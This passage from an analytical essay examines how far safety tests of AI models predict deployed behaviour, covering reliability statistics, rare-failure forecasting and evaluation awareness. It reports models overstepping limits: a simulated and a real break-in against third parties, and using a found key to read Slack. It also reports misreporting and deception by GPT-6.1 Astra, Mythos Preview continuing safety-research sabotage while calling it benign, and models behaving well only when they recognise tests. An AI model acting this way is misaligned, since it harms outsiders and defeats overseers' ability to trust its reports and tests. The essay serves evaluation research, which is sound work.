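AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and Astra may have attacked partly because it suspected that the targets were fake. Transformer raises a matching doubt about the good results, suggesting that Astra may have behaved well because it recognised the tests. Even so, the planted system and AISI's exercise offered a similar forbidden shortcut during a hacking task that was too hard, and OpenAI's result alone would have been a poor predictor of AISI's. A LessWrong review, *GPT-6 Astra*, objects to general claims about alignment based on scores from everyday tasks, and makes the same complaint about Anthropic. Six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded its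 warning that a model that shows no failures in these tests is not necessarily reliable in other settings.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Later that month OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex in October. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation and for telling users what work it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose its actions, and that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that could be unsafe, according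 to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*.

The model was less "lazy" than earlier versions, meaning less likely to give up when it met an obstacle, but Jain described a trade-off between this improvement and staying in scope. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that OpenAI planned to look for the cause of the problems and to keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. Neither Jain's statement nor the press reports give any scores, so outsiders cannot tell what standard the model missed or by how much.

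This is the clearest success for testing. A company found a fault before any customer encountered it and dropped a planned product as a result. But the model never reached customers, so nobody can check whether the fault would have affected them or was a false alarm.

These cases are also a selected sample. Four of the five come from OpenAI, and most of what the public knows about them comes from the companies that made the decisions. Models that pass their tests and then behave well rarely make the news, which makes testing look less reliable than it is, but a model that passes and then does unnoticed harm counts as a success, which has the opposite effect. We can't calculate a success rate from such a sample, but the cases do show how predictions go wrong.

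### Why a good score may not carry over

Sometimes a test measures the wrong thing. On 13 November 2026 Anthropic published recommendations on how to build safety evaluations, which said that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). Its main example is the refusal rate, the share of sensitive requests that a model turns down. A model that refused every question about suicide would score very well on this measure but would not support a person in crisis or direct them to help. Anthropic therefore wants developers to measure harmful compliance and needless refusal together. Similarly, a coding agent that gave up at every obstacle would never exceed its permissions, so a test that only counted violations would rank it as the safest. Jain's remark about laziness suggests that OpenAI faces this trade-off in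 practice.

Anthropic lists other ways a score can mislead, which the Indian newspaper Business Standard summarises. A test made of single questions misses harm that builds up over a conversation. Someone might ask how to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner, and only later questions would reveal a romance scam. In Anthropic's own method, an AI system plays the user, and the model fails if any reply in the conversation is inappropriate. The AI systems that grade answers also make mistakes, such as passing a reply with harmful information because it includes a warning. Results can also change with the order of the options in a multiple-choice question.

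Another problem is that many tests ask a model what it would do instead of observing what it does. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) examines such tests, including one that tells the model it is a babysitter and asks it to choose between keeping the child safe and exposing the child to something potentially lethal. A developer who draws conclusions about an agent from these answers must assume that the answers match what the model does inside a scaffold, the software that feeds a model information and turns its output into actions.

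Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give several reasons to doubt that a model's questionnaire answers predict how it will act as an agent, though they call their case preliminary and the question open. A questionnaire states the morally important fact in a sentence or two and offers a few ready-made answers. A working agent gets a stream of emails, chat messages and files, has to notice the important fact itself, and can do almost anything a person can do at a computer. In one of OpenAI's simulated Codex tasks, for example, an employee asked for help with duplicate notifications. Astra looked through the settings of a running service, found a secret access key and used it to read Slack messages. Nobody had asked Astra whether it would use a key without permission, and it might well have said no.

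A developer may also test one system and release another. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed system's behaviour as *B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*), where *M* is the model, *S* the scaffold and *C* the context, including the users and whoever oversees them. Suppose two hospitals use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes on the model's first answer, while the other uses software that makes the model ask about the patient's allergies and other medicines first. The two systems behave differently, but testing *M* alone cannot reveal the difference.

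Two trained coders scored 16 well-known benchmarks on their coverage of eight aspects of how people work with a model. None measured whether a model helps users check its answers. The same study then tested three models in four scaffolds, from a plain chatbot to one with instructions to help the user verify the answer. Coders rated 180 transcripts on a scale from 0 to 2 without knowing which scaffold had produced them. The verification instructions raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to the maximum of 2. GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 in every scaffold, and Llama 4 Scout, a model from Meta, did best as a plain chatbot. A developer therefore cannot assume that a scaffold will affect one model the same way it affected another.

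This experiment is small and concerns helpfulness in checking answers, which is quite different from dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's computer-use test shows the same pattern with higher stakes. The confirmation policy cut Sol's rate of misaligned outcomes by more than half but reduced Astra's only slightly.

Vishwarupe and colleagues address the objection that companies already monitor their deployed systems through usage figures and A/B tests. They reply that these show whether a system serves the company's goals, which may not be the user's. The GPT-4o update is a good example, since users' approval was part of what misled OpenAI.

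### Finding failures early

Supporters of iterative deployment can reply that most of these cases show the method working, because each stage of release is meant to catch problems that the previous stage missed.

GPT-6.1 Astra fits this description best, and Mythos Preview fits it fairly well. Mythos Preview's failures appeared under monitoring inside the company. Anthropic changed the training in response, found no clear case of a cover-up in the final version, and has also added tests for the behaviour it had missed. But the 24-hour test was meant to determine whether internal use was safe, and its result was falsely reassuring. Anthropic thinks the risk was manageable in the end but calls the surprise a "concerning precedent".

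Ordinary users found the failure in GPT-4o, and some of them may have acted on bad advice before OpenAI withdrew the update. The company could at least do that within days, and it then began to treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a launch. For a fault of that size, a defender of testing can reasonably say that the release process corrected itself.

The Hugging Face break-in fits the defence least well. OpenAI did learn from it, and introduced the planted-system test as a direct result. But the break-in harmed another company, which had not agreed to take part in the experiment, and it happened at a stage that is supposed to come before any risk to outsiders. The fix may also address only part of the problem, since Astra left OpenAI's planted system alone but still attacked third parties in AISI's simulation.

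## How small a risk can testing rule out?

Most of the failures described so far arose because the tests differed from real use. Even if the coding agent's trial jobs were a fair random sample of customers' jobs and the agent behaved the same in both, it could pass every trial and still fail on some fraction of customers' jobs. A short calculation shows how large that fraction could be.

### The rule of three

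Let *p* be the chance that the agent does something seriously wrong on any one job. Assume that the jobs are independent, so a failure on one doesn't change the chance of a failure on another. The chance of getting through one job without a failure is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* jobs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the failure rate *p* were large, a long series of jobs without a failure would be unlikely. By convention, statisticians often reject a failure rate if it would give the observed results a probability below 5 per cent. The largest rate still compatible with *n* clean jobs is therefore the one at which the probability of such a run, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, equals 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate,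 after *n* independent trials without a failure, the rule of three.

For the thousand trial jobs, the bound is 0.003, or three failures per thousand jobs. If the company runs 10,000 jobs without a failure, the bound falls to 0.0003. If customers then give the agent a million jobs a day, the company cannot rule out 300 failures a day from these results alone, though the true number may be much lower or even zero.

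The bound shrinks only in proportion to the number of trials. To lower it to one in a billion, the company would need about three billion clean runs, or more than eight years of testing at a million runs a day. A single failure among the *n* runs would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft engineers ran into this limit decades ago, and NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) worked through it in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Such software typically needed a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. Engineers can check this directly through life testing, running copies of a system until one fails and recording how long it took. For a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight, the expected wait with a single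 copy is about 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies it is still 114 years, and a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate. A requirement of one in a billion per hour is ten times less strict, but the expected wait with one copy is still about 114,000 years.

Engineers can sometimes test faster than real time. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, they could finish testing in 16 days. But a flight-control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so tests at that speed would be no faster than real time. Somebody also has to check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. The developer of a coding agent can easily run thousands of copies at once, but a person or another AI system must still check what the agent did on every job.

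Another approach is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, a program's failure rate per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to about 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to make the program reliable enough for a flight. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

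Redundancy helps less than it would if failures were independent, because programmers tend to make mistakes in the same hard places. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system goes with the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

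Testing might not expose the error. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. That is a thousand times more often than if they failed independently, but engineers who tested them for 100 years would probably never see a joint failure. An AI developer takes a similar risk if it estimates the rate of undetected failures by multiplying the agent's failure rate by the rate at which a monitor misses failures. A task that misleads the agent may also mislead the monitor, especially if both are language models with similar training.

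Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept a reliability requirement low enough to measure or give up on establishing reliability by experiment, and they found neither option appealing.

### What a clean record promises

The rule of three puts an upper bound on the failure rate, but a developer usually wants to know how likely a failure is in the period ahead. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) used Bayesian statistics to answer this in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. In this approach, an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as results come in.

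Take an observer who starts with no idea of the rate and treats every value as equally plausible. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, high rates have become less plausible, and each rate *λ* now has a weight proportional to *e* to the power −*λt*₀. Averaging the chance of surviving another *t* hours over all these rates gives

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

If *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has worked perfectly for a thousand hours has only an even chance of doing so for another thousand. Likewise, after 10,000 jobs without a failure, the odds are even that the next 10,000 will have none. The company can be 95 per cent sure of no failures only for about the next 526 jobs.

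An observer who starts out more confident can reach a stronger conclusion, but most of that confidence was there before the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers want even odds that a system will last a million hours, but have time to test it for only a thousand. A test without failures can bring an observer to even odds only if the observer already thought the chance was nearly 50 per cent (45.8 per cent in one version of the calculation).

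A developer that claims a tiny risk of failure after a modest number of tests must be getting most of its confidence from something other than those tests. Littlewood and Strigini insist that strong prior beliefs need a scientific foundation. Engineers can often get that foundation from a well-understood theory of how a design behaves, and an AI developer would need a theory of alignment for the same purpose.

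A good record with earlier products justifies only limited confidence in the next one. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded in all *n* past uses. If we know nothing else about the method, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If four versions of the coding agent have turned out safe, the fifth has a five in six chance of being safe, even on the generous assumption that all five are alike in the ways that matter.

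Aviation regulators kept certifying software despite these results. The guidelines of the time set no numerical target for software errors, on the grounds that no available method could estimate them with enough confidence, and relied instead on good development practice and documentation. Littlewood and Strigini thought this fell far short of the assurance that airliners needed. But by taking this approach, regulators in one of the most safety-conscious industries had already accepted that tests could not establish the failure rates they wanted.

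### Miles on the road

The rule of three also applies to self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Human driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years.

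That is the best case. If the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, the same fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take some 500 years, to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating it. More common harms are much easier to measure. A company could show that its cars match the human rate of reported injuries by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury, which would take its 100 cars two months.

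Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is very close to RAND's minimum, but the minimum applies only if there are no deaths, and Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries. The baselines also differ, since RAND used deaths on all American roads, while Waymo compares its cars with people driving in the same cities, excluding freeways.

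The evidence is strong for the combined category of crashes with a serious injury or a death. Waymo calculates that its cars had 95 per cent fewer of these than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about three instead of 58. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68 per cent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers had. Austin was the exception, with a higher rate than human drivers. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, so the record may not apply elsewhere.

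So testing did eventually produce good evidence about serious crashes. But Waymo collected much of it while carrying passengers on public streets, after the decision that the evidence would ideally have informed.

### Why runs of an AI model are harder to count

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but runs of an AI model are rarely independent. Suppose the company's 10,000 clean runs consist of 100 different jobs, each repeated 100 times. If the agent's behaviour depended entirely on the job, the repetitions would add no information and the company would have only 100 trials. The bound would then be 3 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent. Most cases lie between these extremes. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per job and *ρ* measures how alike runs of the same job are, from 0 to 1. With a *ρ*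 of only 0.1, the 10,000 runs are equivalent to about 917 independent ones, and the bound is roughly eleven times higher than if all the runs were independent.

Failures in use also come in clusters, because all copies of the agent share the same flaws. A popular software update that causes one copy to fail may cause thousands to fail at the same time. Likewise, the Hugging Face break-in would count as one accident, however many agents took part.

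The tasks people give a model also change. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability varies between users, because they use it for different work, and that nobody then knew how to convert a failure rate measured in one setting into a rate for another. If 1 per cent of the agent's million daily jobs are of a kind that the trial did not include, the clean results set no limit on failures in those 10,000 jobs. New customers, tools and uses can raise that share after release.

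The developer also changes the model. Strictly, each round of training produces a new system, so the count of clean runs restarts from zero, even when the training is meant to remove a fault. Littlewood and Strigini warn that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it makes the program, and that the only way to gain confidence in a repair seems to be another long period without failure.

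The average failure rate hardly matters for users who search for failures on purpose. If a request gets a dangerous answer one time in a thousand, someone who sends it 3,000 times has a 95 per cent chance of getting that answer at least once, by the rule of three in reverse. An attacker who finds wording that works every time can also publish it, which makes a failure that random testing would find once in a billion runs available to anyone. For example, a random sample of ordinary questions taken before release would hardly have included one about bombs written in Morse code.

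### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

A test can give a developer more information than a pass or a fail. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, developed a way to predict failures in a large number of queries from a much smaller number in which none occurred (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025).

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal many times and then a harmful answer. The chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour is its elicitation probability. A developer can estimate it by sampling many answers to the query or, for one specific answer, calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word. Two queries can both pass a test even if one has an elicitation probability of one in a million and the other one in a hundred. The method extrapolates from near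 misses like the second query.

To do so, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. They take the ten highest scores in the test and note, for each, what fraction *S* of all the queries scored higher. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, shows that the far ends of many different distributions take one of three shapes. If the scores follow the shape called Gumbel, the logarithm of *S* falls along a nearly straight line:

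ln *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*.

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten points and extend the line. To predict the worst query among *n*, they set *S* to 1/*n*, read the score off the line and convert it back into a probability.

This means that −ln *p* for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the company tests 1,000 queries and finds that the worst 1 per cent have an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001, and the worst 0.1 per cent of at least 0.001. Between these two thresholds, −ln *p* falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor for each further tenfold increase gives a probability of about 0.006 for the worst query in 10,000, 0.02 for the worst in 100,000 and 0.05 for the worst in a million. The company may have seen no harmful answer in testing, but it can expect a million customer queries to include one with about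 a one-in-twenty chance of producing a harmful answer.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, with 100,000 AI-written queries for each. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent when they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000. They were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off.

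Those tests mostly concerned the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled many answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword that would indicate the behaviour. Their predictions were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, and in 75 per cent of cases they correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time. They also got good results for power-seeking and self-preservation, using 100,000 different sets of instructions for a model, but they tested these only with multiple-choice questions, which they acknowledge have limits.

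The method depends on the line staying straight beyond the last data point. With only ten scores, the forecast can change a good deal depending on which queries are in the test, and the test may be too small to reach the part of the distribution where the line is straight. A separate group of dangerous queries could also be too rare to appear in the sample. For example, if the agent misbehaved only when a file contained one particular phrase, and that phrase occurred in one job in ten million, near misses on ordinary jobs would give no sign of it. Jones and colleagues also assume that queries in use come from the same distribution as test queries, and that attackers do not adapt.

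They checked forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude, from hundreds of queries to hundreds of thousands. They think the method could extend to billions, since that requires only a little more of the same line. Butler and Finelli's argument gives a reason for doubt, because a statistical model that works at failure rates people can measure may still be wrong at rates they cannot. Extrapolation lets a developer say more than the rule of three allows, but in exchange the developer has to accept an assumption about failures nobody has seen. (Other researchers try to estimate rare outputs from a model's internal computations instead.)

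### When a modest bound is enough

How low the failure rate must be depends on how much harm each failure does, and for many harms it need not be as low as one in a billion. If the agent deletes a file and the customer restores it from a backup ten minutes later, customers may gladly accept 300 such failures in a million jobs, especially if human programmers delete files more often.

Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing a system's surroundings so that nobody has to rely on the system being almost perfect. Under British guidelines for nuclear plants, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so the plant needed separate safety mechanisms to reduce the risk further. A company could show that its agent meets that standard with 30,000 independent runs without a failure, which is feasible. It could then keep backups to deal with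 the remaining failures, provided the agent cannot delete the backups too.

Staged release also adds evidence much faster than laboratory testing does. If 100 early customers each give the agent 100 jobs a day, they will produce three million runs in 300 days, enough to lower the bound to one in a million if nothing goes wrong. Kalra and Paddock likewise thought pilot studies might be essential for driverless cars, with developers, insurers, government and consumers sharing liability and regulators revising the rules as results came in.

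People outside the company bear some of the risk of collecting this evidence. Pedestrians who crossed the road in front of early driverless taxis were part of the trial whether or not they had agreed to it. But delay can also hurt people. If Waymo's estimates are right, its cars have already avoided about 55 crashes that would have killed or seriously injured someone, and those crashes would have happened under a rule that required proof of safety before any public driving.

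Suppose the company makes each stage of release as large as all the earlier testing and use combined. If there have been no failures so far, the rule of three limits the expected number in the next stage to about three, however large the stage is. That risk is well worth accepting if a failure means some deleted files. But by Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a company that began with no idea of the failure rate should put the chance of at least one failure in the next stage at one half. If one failure could start a pandemic or let a model escape for good, the company would need some other reason to believe that the rate is far lower than it can infer from its clean record.

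## What does a passed test show if the model can recognise tests?

A clean test record puts an upper bound on the coding agent's failure rate with customers only if the agent behaves the same way in both settings. If it can distinguish trial jobs from real ones, its thousand clean trials show only how it behaves on jobs it classifies as tests, so its failure rate on other jobs could be much higher. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness".

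### Two agents with the same record

Santos-Grueiro (2026) formalises this worry in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. Let *h* be a history, meaning everything the agent has seen and done so far on a job. Testers can observe the agent only on a finite set of histories, *E*. Let *z* be any information the agent has that is correlated with testing, however loosely. For every possible history, each hypothesis *θ* about the agent specifies *π*(*a* | *h*, *z*), the probability that the agent takes action *a* given *h* and *z*.

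The argument needs three assumptions:

- testers see what the agent does only on histories in *E*;
- the hypotheses include some in which the agent's behaviour depends on *z*;
- two of the hypotheses, *θ* and *θ*′, agree on everything in *E* and disagree somewhere outside it.

For example, *θ* could be an agent that always respects its permissions, and *θ*′ one that respects them only when *z* indicates a test. The probability of a test record is the product of the probabilities of each input from the testers and each action by the agent, given everything before it. The testers' inputs are equally probable under both hypotheses and, by the third assumption, so are the agent's actions. Every possible record is therefore equally probable under *θ* and *θ*′, and no way of scoring the records can favour either one. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. More tests of the same kind would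 not help, because their results would also be equally probable under both hypotheses.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with an agent that must cross a ten-by-ten grid containing lava and a bridge. The bridge has guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in real use. One version of the agent avoids lava everywhere. Another steers by the guardrails and fails without them. A third, whose goal is to save steps, takes the safe path where guardrails are dense and a risky shortcut elsewhere. All three would pass every test. The proof covers the second agent, which is merely fragile, as well as the third, which switches strategy, so it doesn't depend on a model intending to deceive.

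The proof is sound, but it relies mainly on its third assumption, which already grants that two such hypotheses exist. Any finite set of observations is compatible with hypotheses that disagree about everything else, so the result depends on a hypothesis space rich enough to contain *θ*′. Large networks can behave like *θ*′, since Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to do so. The proof shows that the test evidence cannot settle whether a model is aligned, but it does not show how likely ordinary training is to produce a model like *θ*′. Santos-Grueiro also presents the result as conditional. Known constraints on what a model does outside the tests could remove the ambiguity, and a theory of alignment would be one source of them.

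The difference between tested and deployed behaviour also has a ceiling. Let *V* be the largest difference in the probability of any kind of action between the two settings, and *I* the information that *z* carries about which setting the agent is in. If the settings are equally likely beforehand, then

*V* ≤ √(2*I*).

If *z* let the agent guess right 60 per cent of the time, *I* would be about 0.02 (in natural units), and *V* could be at most 0.2. A developer worried about failures in one job in 10,000 would need *V* to be below 0.0001. That would require *I* to be under five billionths, and nobody can make a test that realistic.

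*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a companion paper, derives a similar bound from the information a model has extracted at the internal stage where it chooses its actions. This quantity is more practical because a cue that never reaches that stage cannot change what the model does. The developer might reduce the gap by changing the model, even if the tests remained recognisable.

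### How well models recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) credit Needham and colleagues (2025) with the first systematic measurement of whether models can recognise tests. Needham's group gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), that model still scored below a simple human baseline.

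Li and colleagues updated the method. They used 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The tests included some that developers now use in their system cards. They found that questions that work well on one model can work badly on another, so they used a fifth of the transcripts to choose up to five questions for each model from a pool of 20. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

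These scores measure a model's ability to recognise a test when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, since a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. This limit holds only if the model answers honestly, which they say nobody has tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also points out that asking a model afterwards cannot establish whether it had recognised the test while it was working.

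The alternative is to count how often models mention testing without being asked. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, used both methods at the AI Security Institute. They cast four models as research assistants inside an AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. They found no sabotage, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 36.3 per cent of cases when it reasoned before answering, and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1 per cent. GPT-5 never did, but the testers could not see its reasoning.

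A low count can be misleading. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes these results from AISI's later tests:

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions testing unprompted | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks out the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognises a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned testing least but was best at recognising it. A developer who tracked only mentions of testing (the first row) would have concluded that the tests were becoming more convincing.

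*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports a similar mismatch inside six open models. The researchers used 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair referring to a real user and the other to an evaluator, and calculated the average difference in each model's internal activity. That difference separated other test prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model. Yet when the models answered 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, an AI judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers. The strength of the internal signal on a prompt hardly predicted whether the answer would mention testing. In two families of checkpoints saved during training, the signal was already present before fine-tuning and then grew stronger.

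The signal may partly reflect style, because benchmark questions differ from real conversations in style as well as purpose. But these results, like those for Opus 4.6, indicate that a model's not mentioning a test is poor evidence that it is unaware of one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared how often the model mentioned testing in safety tests and in real traffic, and found similar rates except in a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat a model's safeguards). The report called the comparison a useful diagnostic, but would not count silence as evidence that the model was unaware.

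### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model that recognises a test may still behave exactly as it would in real use, just as a driver who notices a speed camera may already have been keeping to the limit. In that case, the model's awareness doesn't distort the result.

Some evidence suggests that models often behave much the same whether or not they think they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models that measured the compliance gap, which is the difference in how readily a model goes along with requests when it thinks it is observed and when it thinks it is not. Only five models had a gap above 1 per cent. The paper also cites a finding that models' stated awareness of being tested had little effect on their behaviour. By contrast, *Xeno-Interpretability* describes an experiment in which models took fewer covert actions, such as hiding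 information from users, when they reasoned explicitly about being in a test. Removing that reasoning could make covert actions more frequent.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it has worked out that its actions there have no consequences. This may partly explain GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks. A developer therefore cannot correct for test awareness by marking down every good score by a fixed amount.

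Later results from UK AISI are hard to interpret for the same reason. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, testers ran Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and two older Claude models through 297 scenarios and found no spontaneous sabotage. When asked, all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use. The result is therefore equally consistent with models that would never sabotage research and models that hold back only when they suspect a test.

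AISI also ran a less direct test, in which it gave each model a work history where an AI had already begun to sabotage the research, then watched whether the model corrected the problem or carried on. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7 per cent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent and Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent, while Opus 4.7 never did. When Mythos Preview continued after a history that included reasoning about sabotage, it presented its work as benign, contrary to its own reasoning, in 65 per cent of cases. The rate for the two 4.6 models was 5 to 8 per cent.

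These numbers show differences between models that the spontaneous test missed completely. But a model may never be given such a history in real use, and AISI does not know how continuing sabotage relates to starting it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that models can sometimes tell that someone else wrote the earlier steps, so they may recognise this kind of test too.

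### The evaluator that declined

In January 2026 Apollo Research, the outside evaluator that later examined OpenAI's models for subversion, gave up on assessing Claude Opus 4.6 because the model very often said that it was in a test. Anthropic had given Apollo an early version of the model on 24 January and a second on 26 January. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but it concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take a long time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment. Apollo and Anthropic wrote in the system card that Apollo's testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6".

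AISI tested a snapshot of the same model and found that it mentioned testing in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. The two organisations used different scenarios, so how often a model mentions testing depends partly on the test. Apollo's scenarios may have been easier to recognise as tests.

Apollo's decision not to give an assessment was reasonable, and more informative than a pass would have been. If it had reported a clean result without the caveat, readers would have counted the absence of misbehaviour in the model's favour. Anthropic relied on other evidence instead, including its own audits and AISI's tests. The case also shows an awkward incentive for developers, because a model that recognised the tests just as well but stopped voicing its suspicions would probably have received an assessment.

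### How much a clean result should count

Apollo gave its clean result almost no weight. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can show how much weight such a result deserves. Here, an agent is misaligned if it would do some specified serious harm in use. The prior, *p*, is the probability that the agent is misaligned, as judged before the test. The test's sensitivity, *s*, is the probability that it detects misalignment if the agent is misaligned. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that the test never raises a false alarm.

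An aligned agent then always passes, and a misaligned one passes with probability 1 − *s*. The probability that an agent which has passed is misaligned is

*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)].

Take a prior of 10 per cent and a sensitivity of 0.5. Out of 1,000 such agents, 100 would be misaligned, and 50 of those would pass, along with all 900 aligned ones. So 50 of the 950 that passed would be misaligned, or 5.3 per cent. The same calculation for other values gives:

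| Prior | *s* = 0 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 0.9 | *s* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 10% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 9.1% | 1.0% |

With a prior of 10 per cent, then, the same clean result can leave the probability of misalignment at about one in 19 or about one in 900, depending on *s*. The result does not reveal *s*, because a test that could never catch anything would always give a clean result, and a nearly perfect test would also give one if the agent were aligned.

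If each test has an independent chance of catching the flaw, running many tests quickly raises their combined sensitivity. Ten such tests, each with a sensitivity of 0.5, would together catch it 99.9 per cent of the time. Evaluation awareness undermines that independence. Suppose half of the misaligned agents that training might produce would recognise every test of a certain kind and behave well whenever they recognised one. No number of those tests could then raise the combined sensitivity above 0.5, and if the prior probability of misalignment were 10 per cent, passing them all could never reduce it below 5.3 per cent. Santos-Grueiro's *θ*′ is the extreme case, in which the sensitivity is zero.

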